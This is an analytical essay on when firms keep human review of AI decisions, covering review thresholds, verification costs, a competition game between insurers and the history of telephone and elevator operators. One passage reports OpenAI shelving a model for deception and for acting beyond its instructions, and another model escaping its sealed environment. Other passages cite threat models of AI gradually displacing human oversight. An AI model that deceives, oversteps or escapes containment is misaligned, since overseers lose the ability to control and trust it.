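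*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) sets out a rule for choosing which cases a person should review. A classifier estimates the probability that, for example, a claim is valid. The system accepts cases above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to a person. If the system accepts a case with a probability of 0.95, it has a 5% chance of being wrong, compared with 50% for a case at 0.5. A firm that wants the most correct decisions from a limited number of reviews should therefore review the cases nearest 0.5. If wrongly refusing a claim does more harm than wrongly paying one, the best range to review is no longer centred on 0.5.

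They simulated 10,000 cases at a time and measured results by the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases the system finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and has a maximum of 1. With 20% of cases under review, the best thresholds gave a score of about 0.93, and further review added less and less. They then tried the method on their own software for matching records, which reached 0.985 with fewer than 3% of cases under review. They had no correct answers to check this second score against, so it assumes that the software's probabilities are accurate. Both scores also assume that reviewers never make mistakes, so they show what selective review could achieve under good conditions.

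*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had correct answers to check the AI systems against, and its results are much less favourable. The study gave 16 systems 750 clinical audits. One type of audit asked whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. The study used half of the cases to set a confidence level below which an audit would go to a clinician, and the other half to test whether the system and clinician together met a reliability target. It assumed that clinicians would get 90% of their cases right.

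On the cases used to set the threshold, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time without help and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a clinician and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. Gemini-3.1-Pro had to send every case because it used only five levels of confidence and no cut-off among them met the target. No system's confidence distinguished its correct audits from its incorrect ones very well. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect audit by the same system, confidence was higher for the correct one between 56% and 71% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 50% for guessing.

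For a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to a clinician. Most of that jump comes from the study's design. Chatrath and colleagues required a margin of five percentage points when they set the confidence level, so a target of 85% meant reaching 90%, which is exactly what they assumed clinicians achieve alone. The comparison between systems is more informative than the size of the jump, because it suggests that a vendor can reduce the need for human review by making a system better at detecting its own errors, even if it makes just as many.

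The assumption about clinicians also limits what review can do. If a system is right 95% of the time on some group of cases, handing those cases to a person who is right 90% of the time makes the results worse.

Unlike full review, selective review misses the errors that a machine makes confidently, because nobody checks those cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this problem in the main American food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target if people reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if people also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. A firm that stops reviewing every case its machine treats as certain therefore has reason to keep checking a sample of them.

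### Will human checking become the bottleneck?

The break-even rule describes one firm at one moment. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) examine what happens across an economy as the costs change. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having an expert verify the result equals the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the outcome to become known, divided by the expert's experience. That time can range from moments, for a programmer checking whether code compiles, to years, for an investor finding out whether a start-up was a good bet.

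A task is cheap to automate if the machine costs less than a human's wage, and affordable to verify if checking costs less than the most anyone will pay for it. These two tests divide tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone: machines do the work and people can check it | Runaway Risk Zone: machines do the work and nobody can afford to check it |
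| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone: people do the work and others can check it | Pure Tacit Zone: people do the work and nobody can afford to check it |

Catalini and colleagues call the human-in-the-loop arrangement unstable because they expect tasks to move into the Runaway Risk Zone. Cheaper computing makes more tasks worth automating, while automation erodes the experience people need to check them.

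They call this erosion the "Missing Junior Loop". Junior staff become experts by doing the routine work that firms automate first. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at the share of time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If people spend half their time this way and experience fades by 10% a year, it settles at 0.5/0.1 = 5. If automation cuts that share to a fifth of their time, experience settles at 2, and verification costs two and a half times as much. A check that cost $0.40 now costs $1.00, so the insurer would drop it even at a 2% error rate. Enough time in realistic simulations could prevent the loss of experience, but someone would have to pay for it.

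As evidence, they cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where firms used AI to replace work rather than to assist with it. This shows that fewer people are starting to gain expertise, but not that experts are already scarce, since a shortage would take years to appear. The model also assumes that people gain no experience from checking a machine's work. If they gain some, the loss of expertise will be smaller.

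Catalini and colleagues also suggest that experts' pay may rise faster than their experience, which works against this argument. Their formula then makes verification more expensive as experience grows and cheaper as it is lost. Both effects could hold if a shortage of experts raised the pay of those who remain, but the simple version of the model doesn't include that.

Experts also help to replace themselves, which the paper calls the "Codifier's Curse". The system can learn from each correction the clerk makes, which in the short run gives the insurer a reason to keep the clerk past the break-even point. At a 1% error rate, the clerk makes six corrections per 1,000 claims, and the insurer loses $100 by having those claims checked. Keeping the clerk still pays if each correction is worth more than about $17 as training data. But as the system learns from the corrections, it makes fewer errors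 for the clerk to find.

In the model, as under the break-even rule, a firm's best verification budget rises with its liability for failures and falls as its AI more reliably does what people intend. The budget also rises with the amount of work the AI does. High volume lets a firm recover the cost of removing a check faster, but also the cost of improving one. At a 2% error rate, a $400,000 tool that raised the clerk's catch rate from 60% to 80% would be worth $0.20 a claim, and an insurer with ten million claims a year would recover the cost in under three months.

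### Must verification take human time?

The forecast depends on verification continuing to require human time. This is partly true by definition, because Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution once a machine can do it. When software starts to run a test that an engineer used to perform by hand, the test no longer counts as human verification. Human verification therefore covers only what machines can't yet check, and how much that will be is an open question.

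Selective review also weakens the link between the amount of work and the time spent checking it. If a firm's AI handles ten times as many cases while the share that needs review falls from 30% to 3%, the reviewers' workload stays the same. *READY or Not* suggests that confidence scores are currently often too poor for this, but vendors can work on improving them.

Sampling weakens the link further, because the human time needed to decide whether a process is good enough doesn't have to grow with its output. Lijo's 352 clean audits give the same assurance about the error rate whether the firm handles 10,000 cases or ten million, provided the sample is random. The firm has to repeat the audits when the model or the work changes, and a sample won't stop a particular bad payment.

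These methods help most where someone can soon establish the right answer. An auditor can check a food-spoilage claim against the receipt today, but would have to wait years to know whether a ten-year investment was wise. The argument that human judgement will be the bottleneck is therefore much stronger for long-term investments.

### Can AI check AI?

A firm could also have a second AI do the checking. Catalini and colleagues call this a false-confidence trap. If the two systems learned from similar data, the checker will tend to accept the first system's mistakes, so more work will appear verified while hidden errors build up. Their model represents this with a large penalty for shared errors, but they assume its size rather than measuring it.

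Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give some support to the worry. They studied 95 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. However, they concluded that independent judges reading the unused evidence could have caught most of the failures. An AI model made these assessments from the records, and nobody tested such judges. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents successfully correct each other.

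Lijo tested an AI reviewer on AI-written briefs containing figures that it could check against company filings. When told the drafting system's true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was a tenth of that, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer missed errors because it checked less, not because it couldn't recognise them. But the experiment controlled the error rate and gave the reviewer an outside source to consult, so it is weak evidence about mistakes that both systems tend to make.

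The case against AI checkers is therefore strongest when the checker resembles the system it checks and has no independent evidence. Catalini and colleagues themselves recommend verifying with models from different lineages.

Even a poor AI checker can be worth running, because it costs so little. If it catches only 10% of the insurer's errors at a cost of $0.01 a claim, it saves $0.10 a claim when 2% of claims are wrong. That leaves 1.8% of claims wrong when they reach the clerk, who catches 60% of those errors and so saves $0.54 a claim, more than the $0.40 the clerk's check costs. If the AI checker catches 60% of the errors, only 0.8% of claims are still wrong, and the clerk's check saves $0.24, less than it costs. The insurer needs someone to examine a sample of claims independently to find out how many errors its AI checker catches.

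## Does competition always strip the checkpoint out?

An insurer that loses $0.10 a claim by keeping its clerk can decide to accept the loss. Several writers on AI risk argue that competition will take this choice away, because firms that keep a person in the process will lose business to firms that don't. If they are right, a switching cost or a careful manager will only delay removal, and checkpoints that prevent harm will disappear along with the useless ones. The strength of the argument depends on what customers reward and who pays for mistakes, which vary by industry.

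### The argument and its premises

The simplest argument that competition removes the human checkpoint comes from the essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only gives answers for people to act on, while an agent AI acts by itself. Some people have proposed building only tool AIs because they come with a human checkpoint. Branwen expects agents to displace them, partly because people are slow. If a person takes up half the time a trading firm spends on each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the firm's speed.

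The gain from removing the person also grows as the algorithm gets faster. If the algorithm and the person each take one second, removing the person makes decisions twice as fast. If the algorithm takes only a hundredth of a second, it makes them 101 times as fast. The insurer could save at most $0.40 a claim, the cost of its check, but the gain in speed has no such limit.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people compete with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the program do most of the play and picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. Chess suits the argument unusually well, though, because every game soon has a clear result and nobody outside the game gets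 hurt.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet the three conditions for natural selection: variation between individuals, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how fast variants spread. He also argues that firms will copy whichever systems do best. Overseers check the output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, firms remove the oversight to save money. An AI that is closely integrated into a firm's daily work is also harder to switch off, so it is more likely to stay in use.

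A clean record is a poor reason to stop checking for rare, enormous mistakes, though it may be a good reason to stop checking for small ones. If one claim in a million triggered an error costing $100 million, an insurer with 100,000 claims a year would see no such error in about nine years out of ten, yet would lose $10 million a year on average. A $40,000 check that caught only 1% of these errors would pay for itself, although most managers would never see it catch one. Hendrycks's mechanism is therefore most worrying for this kind of check.

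Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* adds the effect of trade between firms. In Critch's fictional "production web", companies that automate their management close deals faster and increasingly deal with one another, while companies that automate less fall behind. The outcome is the same whether managers are automated first, engineers are automated first, or banks automate to keep up, so persuading any one firm to hold back would change little. Keeping a human checkpoint can therefore lose a firm more business even if nothing changes inside the firm, because its partners have become less willing to wait.

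In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole societies. They expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps until they can't compete at all. A firm can copy an AI for the price of the computing, while a person takes years to train. Employers also pay social contributions and meet safety standards for people, with few equivalent costs for AI, so a firm may replace someone who would be cheaper under equal rules. They worry more about the wider economy, which serves people partly because it needs their work. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour. If that share falls towards zero, workers lose the power to strike and much of their spending power, while automated firms gain money to influence governments.

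| Source | Why the checkpoint goes | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Branwen | The person slows or worsens decisions | Customers reward speed or accuracy, and the machine alone is not considerably worse |
| Hendrycks | Firms copy the systems that do best with less oversight | Less supervised systems spread faster, and firms and governments don't coordinate to stop them |
| Critch | Automated firms prefer fast partners | Firms can switch partners, and countries compete to attract them |
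| Kulveit and colleagues | Firms that delegate more outcompete the rest | AI can do nearly all the work, and political resistance weakens as firms need people less |

### A game between two firms

A small game shows how two firms could remove a check that both would rather keep. The firms are insurers competing for the same customers, and each chooses whether to employ clerks to check its claims. The table gives their yearly profits in millions of dollars, with the first insurer's profit first.

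| | Second insurer keeps the check | Second insurer removes it |
|---|---|---|
| First insurer keeps the check | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| First insurer removes it | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

The two insurers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by removing the check, whatever the other does. It earns 14 instead of 10 if its rival keeps the check, and 7 instead of 4 if its rival has removed it. So both remove it and earn 7, although they would each have earned 10 if both had kept it.

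Now suppose the law makes any insurer without the check pay 5 for the harm its errors do. An insurer that removes the check then earns 9 instead of 10 if its rival keeps it, and 2 instead of 4 if its rival removes it too, so both keep it. Any charge above 4 has the same effect. If the charge is below 3, both insurers still remove the check. If it is between 3 and 4, one removes the check and the other keeps it, because removing it is profitable only if the rival keeps it.

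The insurers might keep their checks without any charge if they expect to compete for many years. Suppose each keeps its check until the other removes one, and then removes its own for good. The first to remove its check gains 4 in the first year and loses 3 in every year after that. Keeping the check is then better for an insurer that values next year's profit at more than about 57% of this year's. But each insurer has to be able to see whether the other has kept its check, which is hard because a clerk who approves everything unread looks much the same from outside as one who reads.

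The dilemma assumes that both insurers earn less once both have removed the check. This is reasonable if removal mainly wins customers from the other insurer and the extra errors cost both insurers money. If both would earn 12 without the check, there is no dilemma for the insurers. In that case, either competition is removing a legacy checkpoint or the insurers are leaving their customers to pay for the errors.

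### What weakens the pressure

Liability protects a human check only if it costs a firm more than the firm gains by removing the check. Trading firms already bear their own trading losses, yet Branwen argues that no high-frequency trader could keep many people involved in its decisions and stay profitable. The example is Knight Capital, whose software malfunctioned and whose losses mounted before people could intervene. Insurance can help by turning the cost of a rare disaster into a premium that a manager sees every year. But this protects a check only if the premium depends on whether someone is checking, and an insurer can set such a premium only if it has loss records from firms with and without the check.

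Customers who pay extra for a human check have the same effect in the game as a charge on removing it. They would have to add more than 4 to the profit of an insurer that kept its check. Allianz's assurance that a claims professional is always responsible suggests it thinks some customers care. But it still automated almost half of its German pet claims, so any such demand was too weak to have a person check every claim. Neither fact measures what customers would pay, and many may not know whether anyone looked at their claim.

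Market power removes the incentive to take customers from a rival. If one company owned both insurers, it would earn 20 with both checks, 18 with one and 14 with none, so it would keep both. A real monopolist may still remove a check to save wages, and its protection from rivals may not last. Hendrycks describes how Microsoft's dominance helped keep its Internet Explorer browser in use, since some websites required it and users couldn't remove it. People eventually left for better browsers, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. A dominant firm could probably afford an expensive human check for years, but not indefinitely once customers had alternatives.

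A rule that binds every rival solves the dilemma directly. Practitioners who predicted that oversight would loosen made an exception for defence surveillance because of such a rule. But military experience also shows how a rule can weaken in practice. Branwen reports that the US Air Force struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its growing drone fleet, and that there were signs that operational pressure was turning them into rubber stamps.

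Kulveit and colleagues and their critics disagree mainly about whether governments will pass and keep such rules. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who see their influence shrinking may organise, strike or vote for restrictions, and countries may take different paths. Jedlička is right that such opposition could redirect the whole process, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider it. They argue that automated firms will use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, because opposition is most likely to work while employers still need the people who are objecting.

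A check may also survive because it costs too little to bother removing. Muric and Minton's record-matching software, for instance, sent fewer than 3% of cases to a person. But even a cheap check can become a significant delay as the machine gets faster. If a machine takes 99 minutes on a job and a person takes one, removing the person saves 1% of the time, but if the machine later needs only one minute, removing the person saves half. A firm can avoid this delay by letting the work go ahead while the person watches, which moves the person from in the loop to on the loop. A trading firm, for example, can take people out of individual trades but still limit what its algorithm may buy and employ someone who can shut it down.

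### What strengthens it

Rivals under laxer law can undo the effect of liability. If only the first insurer faces the charge of 5, it keeps its check and earns 4, while the second removes its own and earns 14. The first insurer is losing customers to the second and is worse off than when neither had a check. In one version of Critch's story, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose significance. Critch also notes that competitors have sometimes raced to raise their standards, and that competition probably works differently across industries. A country with a large market can also apply its rules to everyone who sells there, so that local and foreign firms face the same requirements.

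The drone pilots' experience suggests that growing volume makes the pressure worse where every case needs a person, because an employer has to recruit and train staff as fast as the work grows. Volume matters much less where a firm checks a fixed sample. The pressure for speed is hardest to resist where speed is the product, as in high-frequency trading. A customer who waits five minutes for a food-spoilage payment loses almost nothing, so an insurer gains little by cutting the wait to a second.

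Losses that fall on outsiders may matter even more than competition does. Michigan's unemployment agency had no rival to undercut it, yet it let its MIDAS system accuse people of fraud without human involvement, and the people wrongly accused bore the losses. Competing firms that can pass their losses on to outsiders have no reason to keep a useful check or to agree with one another to keep it. They may even work together to oppose a law that would require it.

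### The model that OpenAI shelved

A recent decision by OpenAI seems to contradict the argument. OpenAI had planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions. People had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). That ability would have helped to sell the model, but it was closely related to one of the faults that stopped the launch.

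The release decision is itself a human checkpoint, and here it changed the outcome. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice. Those leaders also have to worry about revenue, so they had a reason to let the model through. Legal duties don't obviously explain why they stopped it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on its legal obligations published in May 2026, describes the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The company had taken another costly step in August, when it paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped the sealed environment it was running in, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing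 frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

There are also good reasons to call it a delay, as Beaumont (2026) did in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it already had new products to sell. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). Political pressure may also have played a part, because the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. And OpenAI was not holding back dangerous abilities in general. *Path to Astra* had rated GPT-6 Astra at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released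 the model.

The decision refutes the claim that competition always removes a checkpoint as soon as the checkpoint costs money. It is much weaker evidence about the long run, because OpenAI gave up only a month or two of sales of one upgrade. A working checkpoint should often cause this kind of delay, while the developer fixes the fault before releasing the product. If GPT-6.2 Astra did better on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, the checkpoint improved the product, but if OpenAI relaxed the tests instead, competition still effectively removed the checkpoint a little later.

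OpenAI doubts that a company can hold back for long by itself. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues that a lab that holds back can lose ground to its rivals, and proposes safety standards for all labs. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for government measures that change the labs' incentives. In the two-firm game, a firm that wanted to keep its check and feared a rival without one would make such proposals. A leading firm might also make them to slow its competitors, so they are poor evidence of OpenAI's motives. They do show that one of the main participants accepts the central premise of the argument from competition.

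### Would people keep the roles that matter?

Many economists expect people to keep valued roles even when machines can do most work. One reason is comparative advantage, the principle that a task should go to whoever gives up the least valuable alternative work to do it. Suppose an hour of computing time is worth $60 when used to check claims and $600 when used to draft contracts. An insurer short of computing time would use it for contracts and pay a clerk to check claims, even if the clerk were slower and less accurate. The argument depends on computing staying scarce. If the insurer can cheaply buy enough for both jobs, it has no reason to pay the clerk more than the computing would cost.

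Another reason is that people sometimes value human involvement in itself. Defendants may want a human judge, and patients a human doctor, even if a machine would reach the same decision. Economists also point out that when earlier machines took over particular tasks, workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may compete with people across nearly all mental work, which would leave workers far fewer tasks to move to.

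But these arguments are mostly about jobs, and a job need not include power over a machine. A former claims clerk might earn a good living comforting customers after a flood while software decides every payment. Comparative advantage gives no reason to expect people to approve or stop what machines do. The preference for humans gives some reason, but mainly in roles that customers can see, such as the judge's. Few people care who checks an insurer's payment file. So the economists' claims about employment and the AI risk writers' claims about checkpoints could both be true.

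Employment figures therefore can't settle the matter. A better test would compare firms that use the same software and have the same liability but face different levels of competition. If competition removes checkpoints, firms with less competition should keep theirs longer, and once a firm with more competition drops a check and gains customers, its rivals should soon do the same. If customers value human judgement enough, firms that keep a check should be able to charge more for it and hold their market share. In both cases, researchers would need to plant errors to find out whether the remaining people were still catching any. Among AI developers, the most informative case would be a company that held back a model for a year while a rival sold a better one.

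## Why did telephone and elevator operators outlast the machines that could replace them?

AT&T, the largest American firm for most of the twentieth century, had little competition and was slow to replace its telephone operators. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a machine that could connect calls without an operator. AT&T opened its first dial service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and replaced its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978. Elevator operators also kept working for decades after the invention of elevators that passengers could run themselves. Lock-in is one possible explanation, but a role can also survive because the machine isn't good enough yet or costs more than it saves.

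### What AT&T built around its operators

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, argue that AT&T struggled to replace its operators because nearly everything else it did depended on them. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In a large city, an "A" operator took the caller's request and usually passed it to a "B" operator, who rang the other person. The A operator timed the call and wrote the ticket for the bill. Operators also looked up numbers, dealt with emergencies and helped callers with bad lines. In 1920 they made up 65% of the telephone industry's workers, so their wages largely determined what a call cost. Regulators had to approve any change in prices.

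Telephones had no dials because callers only had to speak to an operator. In cities with several exchanges, a caller asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, and a dial with ten numbers couldn't transmit a name. AT&T printed letters beside the numbers so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. The company then had to issue new telephones and directories, and it used newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations to teach people to dial. Some customers resented having to place their own calls. Exchanges needed new wiring, sometimes new buildings, and temporary operators until the changeover.

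Strowger's machine of 1889 could not have done the job of AT&T's operators. When AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s, it found no real savings and no better service. The machines did not match operators for speed and accuracy until about 1917, and AT&T then recommended them for large cities. A delay measured from 1889 therefore includes almost three decades in which engineers were still making the machine good enough. Some of that engineering was needed because the new switches had to work alongside manual exchanges, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from this interdependence and how much from the machine's own limits.

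### The integral-task model

Feigenbaum and Gross call a task "integral" if it interacts with all the firm's other activities, so that replacing it means changing them too. In their model, a firm carries out several activities, such as billing and publishing directories. Each activity has one task of its own and also uses the integral task, which for AT&T was connecting calls. The firm can automate any task for a fixed cost. For each unit the firm produces, an activity then costs

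1 − ½α × (how many of its two tasks the firm has automated) − β (if both tasks use the same method).

Here α is the saving from automating both tasks, and β is the benefit of matching them. An operator who writes a billing ticket while connecting a call provides that benefit. So does a switch that sends its records straight to an automatic billing system, but a switch cannot use an operator's handwritten ticket.

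Suppose α is $0.20, β is $0.15 and the firm has five activities. If people do everything, each activity costs $0.85, for a total of $4.25. If the firm automates only the integral task, it saves $0.10 on each activity but loses the $0.15 benefit of matching, so the total rises to $4.50. That change is a bad investment even if it is free, as it is whenever β is more than half of α. Automating everything lowers the total to $3.25, a saving of $1 a unit, but the firm has to pay for six changes. If each change costs $100,000, the firm must produce 600,000 units to recover its money.

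The full model also lets the firm change its prices and makes costs rise faster as activities multiply, but the result about the switch doesn't depend on either. The model explains why a firm might do nothing for years and then change everything at once. The firm isn't stuck in a bad position, because it chooses the method for every task and converts as soon as full conversion pays. The model assumes the size of β, which nobody has measured for AT&T.

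### What happened when a city switched to dial

To see what else changed when AT&T automated, Feigenbaum and Gross used company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date the arrival of dial service in 688 cities by April 1940. They then used the censuses from 1910 to 1940 to compare telephone employment in cities that had and had not switched. The main comparison covers 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. These smaller cities usually had a single exchange and changed over all at once.

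| Local telephone workers | Change after dial service began |
|---|---|
| Female operators | −36% |
| Male electricians | −10% |
| Female clerks | +11% |
| Male electrical engineers | +14% |
| Male mechanics | +7% |
| Managers | +9% |
| All workers | −23% |

These percentages come from converting the study's logarithmic estimates. The study's text overstates both declines, giving nearly 50% for operators and 30% for all workers. Many operators stayed because the company still needed them for long-distance calls, information and emergencies. Those who stayed were older on average, probably because the remaining calls were harder to handle.

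The growth in clerks, engineers and mechanics is good evidence that AT&T reorganised its work around the machine, but weaker evidence that the need to reorganise caused the delay. The census was taken only every ten years, so a quick and cheap reorganisation could have left the same pattern.

Operators had good reason to oppose dial service. *Answering the Call of Automation*, a companion study by Feigenbaum and Gross, found that women who were operators when dial service arrived were more likely to be in lower-paid work, or out of work, ten years later. Their union representatives confronted AT&T's executives at Congressional hearings. But no law required an operator, and the share of AT&T's telephones with dial service rose from 32% in 1930 to 60% in 1940.

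### Why small towns waited longest

Interdependence explains the years before 1919 better than the six decades after. Once AT&T had converted some exchanges, it could repeat the procedure elsewhere. By 1940, dial service had reached 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study and 79% of the next 50, but only 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the rest.

Feigenbaum and Gross attribute this pattern to the number of possible connections. An exchange with 1,000 subscribers has 499,500 possible pairs of callers, while one with 10,000 has about 50 million. If the cost of manual switching rises in proportion to the number of pairs, a machine saves about a hundred times as much in the larger exchange. This probably exaggerates the difference. Between 1902 and 1917, before AT&T had any dial service, the number of American telephones grew about fivefold, yet the industry's employees per million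 calls fell from 15.5 to 12.0. These figures cover all workers in exchanges of every size, so costs could still have risen in big cities, but the figures give no sign that they rose as fast as the formula implies.

A machine with a high fixed cost pays off first where it replaces the most labour, and 43.5% of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940. Even a company starting afresh in a small town might have hired an operator. The main exception was some small independent companies that bought Strowger's system early because they couldn't easily staff a rural exchange all night. The machine let them offer overnight service that they otherwise couldn't.

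### Was monopoly the cause?

Regulators limited AT&T's profits to a set return on its capital, which made it attractive for the company to buy expensive equipment and then ask for higher prices. Newspapers reported price rises "because of added expense of the dial system". So a monopoly's weak incentive to cut costs may not explain why AT&T automated slowly. Feigenbaum and Gross also point out that the change took just as long elsewhere. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia took from 1912 to 1991.

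The foreign cases show that American regulation can't be the whole explanation. They are less useful for judging the effect of monopoly, because state postal services ran the telephones in both countries and also had little competition. Feigenbaum and Gross accept that nobody can know how fast a competitive industry would have automated. They suspect it would have been slower, since rivals would have split the market and each would have had fewer calls to spread the cost of a machine over. But the independent companies that adopted Strowger's system before AT&T are some evidence that competition would have sped up automation.

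AT&T's early delay is at most second-degree path dependence, in which people choose sensibly given what they know and changing course later would cost more than it gained. The company designed its business around operators before it had a usable machine, and it began to replace them soon after its own studies showed that the machine would pay in large cities. The delay would be a remediable error only if AT&T could have profited by converting sooner. The closest evidence for this is that AT&T had to win over sceptical managers at its local companies, but nobody has shown that their caution lost money. Ordinary costs seem to explain the later delay in small towns.

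Strict lock-in was also unlikely at AT&T. The company owned its equipment maker and its local telephone companies, so it could plan most of the change itself. Shops that introduced barcode scanners in the 1970s had less control, because they needed their suppliers to put barcodes on the packaging.

### Elevator operators

Automatic elevators also existed before they could do an operator's whole job. In Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, the historian Lee Gray traces push-button control to an 1886 patent. Passengers were soon running elevators themselves in private houses and small apartment buildings, but each car answered only one call at a time. In May 1925, according to Elevator World, engineers at the manufacturer Otis applied for a patent on an operatorless system that could pick up everyone going the same way. Other designs by the same team that year kept an operator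 to start the car and work the doors.

Automatic elevators could save owners the cost of operators. An Otis representative calculated in 1927 that two elevators running day and night needed four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year. Yet busy buildings generally kept their operators. Passengers had to open and close the doors of automatic elevators by hand, while elevators with operators had powered doors. Gray suggests that powered doors may have seemed unsafe without an operator present. The engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted in The Health Care Blog, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first elevator without an operator to 1950, in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. Those were actually the first such elevators in a new office building, since apartment houses had used simpler ones for decades. Busy offices therefore began using automatic elevators soon after suitable ones became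 available.

One common explanation for the operators' survival is that passengers trusted them. When automatic elevators were new, people "walked in and looked and walked right back out", Gray said on a podcast quoted by Gizmodo. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* also says that operators gave riders confidence. *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), a news report from New York, describes young women who waited for other passengers before boarding an automatic car. But most of the city's operators had already gone by then, so the lasting fear had not stopped the change. Some new buildings had put television cameras in their elevators for the doorman to watch, so the person who reassured riders was now in the lobby instead of the car.

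Building rules seem to have mattered less than trust. One local code in New York State, published by eCode360, requires a competent operator in every passenger elevator except "full automatic push-button elevators", so the requirement ends once the owner installs one of those. New York City's code, published by American Legal Publishing, requires buildings of 75 feet or more to have someone available who can run an elevator for the fire department, but that person doesn't have to ride in the car all day. The code also exempts some automatic elevators in buildings up to 150 feet. Other cities may have had stricter rules.

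### Did the 1945 strike end the job?

Unions are the third usual explanation, and in the popular story they brought about their own members' replacement by striking in 1945. US Census Bureau counts don't show that the job of elevator operator ended soon after that strike. According to Gizmodo, "in 1945, everything changed" when New York's elevator operators went on strike, kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in taxes. The Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945) reported that thousands of workers were still idle on the fifth day, and that Mayor La Guardia said the strike had cost employers and workers millions of dollars.

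| Year | Elevator operators in the US | Telephone operators in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 41,000 | 190,000 |
| 1930 | 68,000 | 249,000 |
| 1940 | 87,000 | 214,000 |
| 1950 | 97,000 | 375,000 |
| 1960 | 77,000 | 372,000 |
| 1970 | 37,000 | 420,000 |

The country had more elevator operators five years after the strike than five years before it, and the steepest fall came in the 1960s. In an earlier New York strike, in 1936, more than 10,000 operators in 2,500 buildings stopped work for two weeks (Wanganui Chronicle, *New York Strike Ends*, 1936). The occupation kept growing after that strike.

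The strike could still have persuaded owners to order automatic elevators that arrived years later. In *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*, the union's president puts the number of New York operators at 35,000 in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, a much faster fall than the national one. The faster fall could be a lasting effect of the strike, but it could also reflect the city's many tall offices, where owners had a lot to save. The first new office buildings with automatic elevators were in Dallas and New Orleans, and the Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011) says the design was partly meant to save staffing costs.

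In 1963 the Empire State Building's managers planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators, dismiss 65 operators and recover the cost within five years. That implies saving at least $6,150 a year per operator, compared with about $1,000 in Otis's 1927 calculation, though prices in general had also risen. The strike probably hastened a change that better doors and higher wages would have brought anyway.

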